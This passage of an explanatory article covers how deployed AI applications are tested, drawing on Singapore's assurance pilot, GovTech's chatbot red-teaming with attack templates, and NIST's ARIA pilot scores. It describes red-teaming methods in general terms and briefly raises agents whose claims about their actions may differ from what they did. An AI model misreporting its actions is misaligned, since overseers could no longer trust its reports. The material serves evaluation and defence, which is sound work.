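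The institute also recommends comparing what an agent claims to have done with what it actually did. If the airline requires an identity check before any refund, the tester can check that the steps happened in that order. For an open-ended task, several routes may be equally good, so the tester should look at the outcome, such as whether the right booking has changed. The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes explored realistic test environments in a joint exercise on agents. IMDA and the Foundation have followed the pilot with a Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends both as references for outside testers with limited resources.

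### How many failures are acceptable?

IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a tool for medical diagnosis has to be more accurate than one for general customer enquiries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests two ways for deployers to set their own. Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and the deployer must fix and retest every one it finds. For other failures, the deployer can compare the application with an earlier version, a similar product or human staff.

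An airline might have zero tolerance for showing one customer another's booking, but a rule that allows no failures in a test is less strict when the test has fewer cases. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred cases, so an application could have passed without a single failure and still had a leak rate close to 1%.

Detecting very rare failures requires far more tests than a guest article in the pilot report suggests. In it, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. With that many independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% requires about 92,000 prompts.

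Comparisons also require large samples. If human agents give wrong refund answers 5% of the time and the assistant 8% of the time, the airline needs about 1,060 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An application can also pass a comparison with its previous version because both are bad. If the airline compares each version only with the one before, small declines can add up without any version failing.

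### Two government chatbots

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, ran a separate pilot on two chatbots for the public. Goh and colleagues first listed undesirable content, specialised advice and political content as the risks relevant to a government service. A chatbot's summary of a parliamentary debate could be harmless by a provider's standards but still make the civil service look partisan. Some test prompts were in Singlish, the local form of English, or used local terms for illegal products.

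The researchers wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to produce 21 harder versions of each, or 33,600 in all. The larger set tests how well a chatbot resists different attacks, but it covers no more subjects than the original 1,600. The researchers tested each chatbot as a black box, without seeing its internal steps, and used refusals as the main sign of safety. Language models recognised refusals better than the other methods tried, because the two chatbots declined requests in different ways.

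Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed emerging risks before launch and gave the development teams a chance to fix them. They didn't publish the safety scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was. They also warn that a perfect score doesn't rule out other attacks, and that a chatbot with a poor score may still be acceptable if, for example, users have to log in, which discourages abuse.

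More broadly, they worry that this kind of testing could shift the burden of evaluation away from the companies that develop the models, and they intend it to add to those companies' own tests. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite danger, that application developers skip testing because they trust the model they have built on. Both concerns are reasonable, and how to divide the testing depends partly on who can fix a fault. A deployer that finds its assistant giving unsafe answers from safe documents can add a filter or change models, but only the provider can retrain a closed model. Deployers therefore need a way to report such failures to the provider, as the three-layered blueprint proposed.

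### NIST's three ways of testing

NIST's programme is called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). For its pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications worked in three everyday settings that stood in for more serious risks:

- A TV guide had to discuss a series without spoilers, which represented private or dangerous information.
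- A meal planner had to respect dietary needs. This represented risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- A travel planner had to avoid inventing places and routes, as a test of confident false statements.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. In "model testing", a fixed set of questions checks whether an application can do what its developer claims. Despite the name, this tests the finished application and is not a model audit. In red-teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task. An application commits a violation if it releases forbidden information or withholds permitted information, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

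The red-teaming event was open to adults living in the US, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) based the scores published in *Branching Out* on ratings from only 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers, along with expert annotations of 196 sessions. They converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and used the highest score across the three levels as an application's overall score.

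The first three columns of figures below are the official scores. For red-teaming and field testing, these combine the annotators' ratings with those of the people who used the application. The last two columns show averages of the annotators' ratings alone, on the five questions they answered at all three levels. These averages were calculated from the appendix that NIST (2025) published.

| Application | Scripted questions | Red-teaming | Field testing | Red-teaming, shared questions | Field testing, shared questions |
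|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner, proprietary model | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV guide, open model | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner, fine-tuned open model | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

On the shared questions, red-teaming found more risk than ordinary use in all three applications, as one would expect. The scripted questions made the travel planner and TV guide look safer than either red-teaming or ordinary use did, but made the meal planner look far riskier.

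Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators saw, the application may have handled isolated questions badly, or the script may have been unlike real use. The first explanation can't account for most of the gap, because the annotators' own average was 6.30 for the script and 2.84 for field testing. The script is a more likely cause, because it had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs. Two of them began "Actually, this is what I meant", which would have referred to a conversation that didn't exist if the test sent each prompt separately.

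The TV guide's official field score is high because users found the guide unhelpful and incomplete. The score also depends on how the researchers combined the questionnaire answers: they used the median of five items, which was 5.00. Using the average, 3.33, would have lowered the field score from 4.29 to 3.46, slightly below the red-teaming score. NIST's largest differences are therefore worth investigating, but the smaller ones could easily come from choices in the calculation.

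Users and annotators also noticed different things. In field testing, the users' answers about spoilers gave the TV guide a risk score of 0.0, while the annotators gave it 3.26 for rule violations. Someone who hasn't watched a series often can't tell that a detail is a spoiler, just as a patient may not know that medical advice is wrong. The annotators couldn't know whether a reply had satisfied the user. An application audit needs both judgements and should report them separately.

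Expert annotators could not always reach a judgment either. Of the 964 annotations about violations that NIST initially collected, 111 were "unable to determine". For unnecessary information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red-teaming. Greenberg and colleagues interpret the high scores as a recurring weakness. But applications with different models and tasks would rarely match so closely, so the scores may reflect the annotators' habits or the scoring method more than the products.

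### Comparing applications

Readers can't tell from the table above which of the three applications is safest. NIST warns against comparing them, because each had a different task and the pilot didn't measure the uncertainty in the scores. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) makes the same objection to comparing different applications by attack success rate. For example, a bank's chatbot that resists 99% of attempts to make it swear may be more or less dangerous than one that resists 90% of attempts to make it reveal an account balance, depending on what else each can do.

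This is a serious drawback for a buyer choosing between products, or a regulator who wants to find the worst ones. Several participants in the Singapore pilot asked for common standards, ideally so that two testers would get the same result for the same system. But results are easier to compare when a test leaves out the deployer's own rules and documents, and those are often the reason for testing the application. In GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says the agency sees a need for both general and context-specific tests. A buyer could get much of the benefit of both by giving competing products the same questions, based on its own work, and having the same people score the answers.

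### Testing on a small budget

In the Singapore pilot, many tests took 50 to 100 hours of the deployer's and tester's time over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. A bank can easily spare that time, but a small company may not have anyone who can design the test. The company would also have to repeat part of the work whenever the provider replaces the model. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval says in the pilot report that cost and complexity are a particular problem for organisations without specialist staff or large security budgets.

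The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises testers with few resources to begin with a small, focused sample and expand it once they know where the problems are. Free software can run the tests, and a deployer can reuse its questions and correct answers to test the next version. Expert judgement is expensive to replace, because someone has to know an airline's refund rules or a hospital's guidelines well enough to write the correct answers.

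Kennedy and colleagues suggest that public red-teaming exercises could help small and medium-sized companies. After the ARIA event, the organisers picked a team from its 30 highest scorers to test office software at a security conference. Such events can give a small company access to skilled attackers it couldn't hire. They are less useful for estimating how often ordinary customers get wrong answers, because participants are trying to cause failures.

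NIST is also working on instructions that organisations can follow themselves. In September 2026, it published a manual for planning ARIA-style tests. According to UMBC (2026), another project, TEVV-Athlon, offers a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own system. NIST (2026) invited comments on the draft until October 6, including from people who use test reports to decide what to buy.
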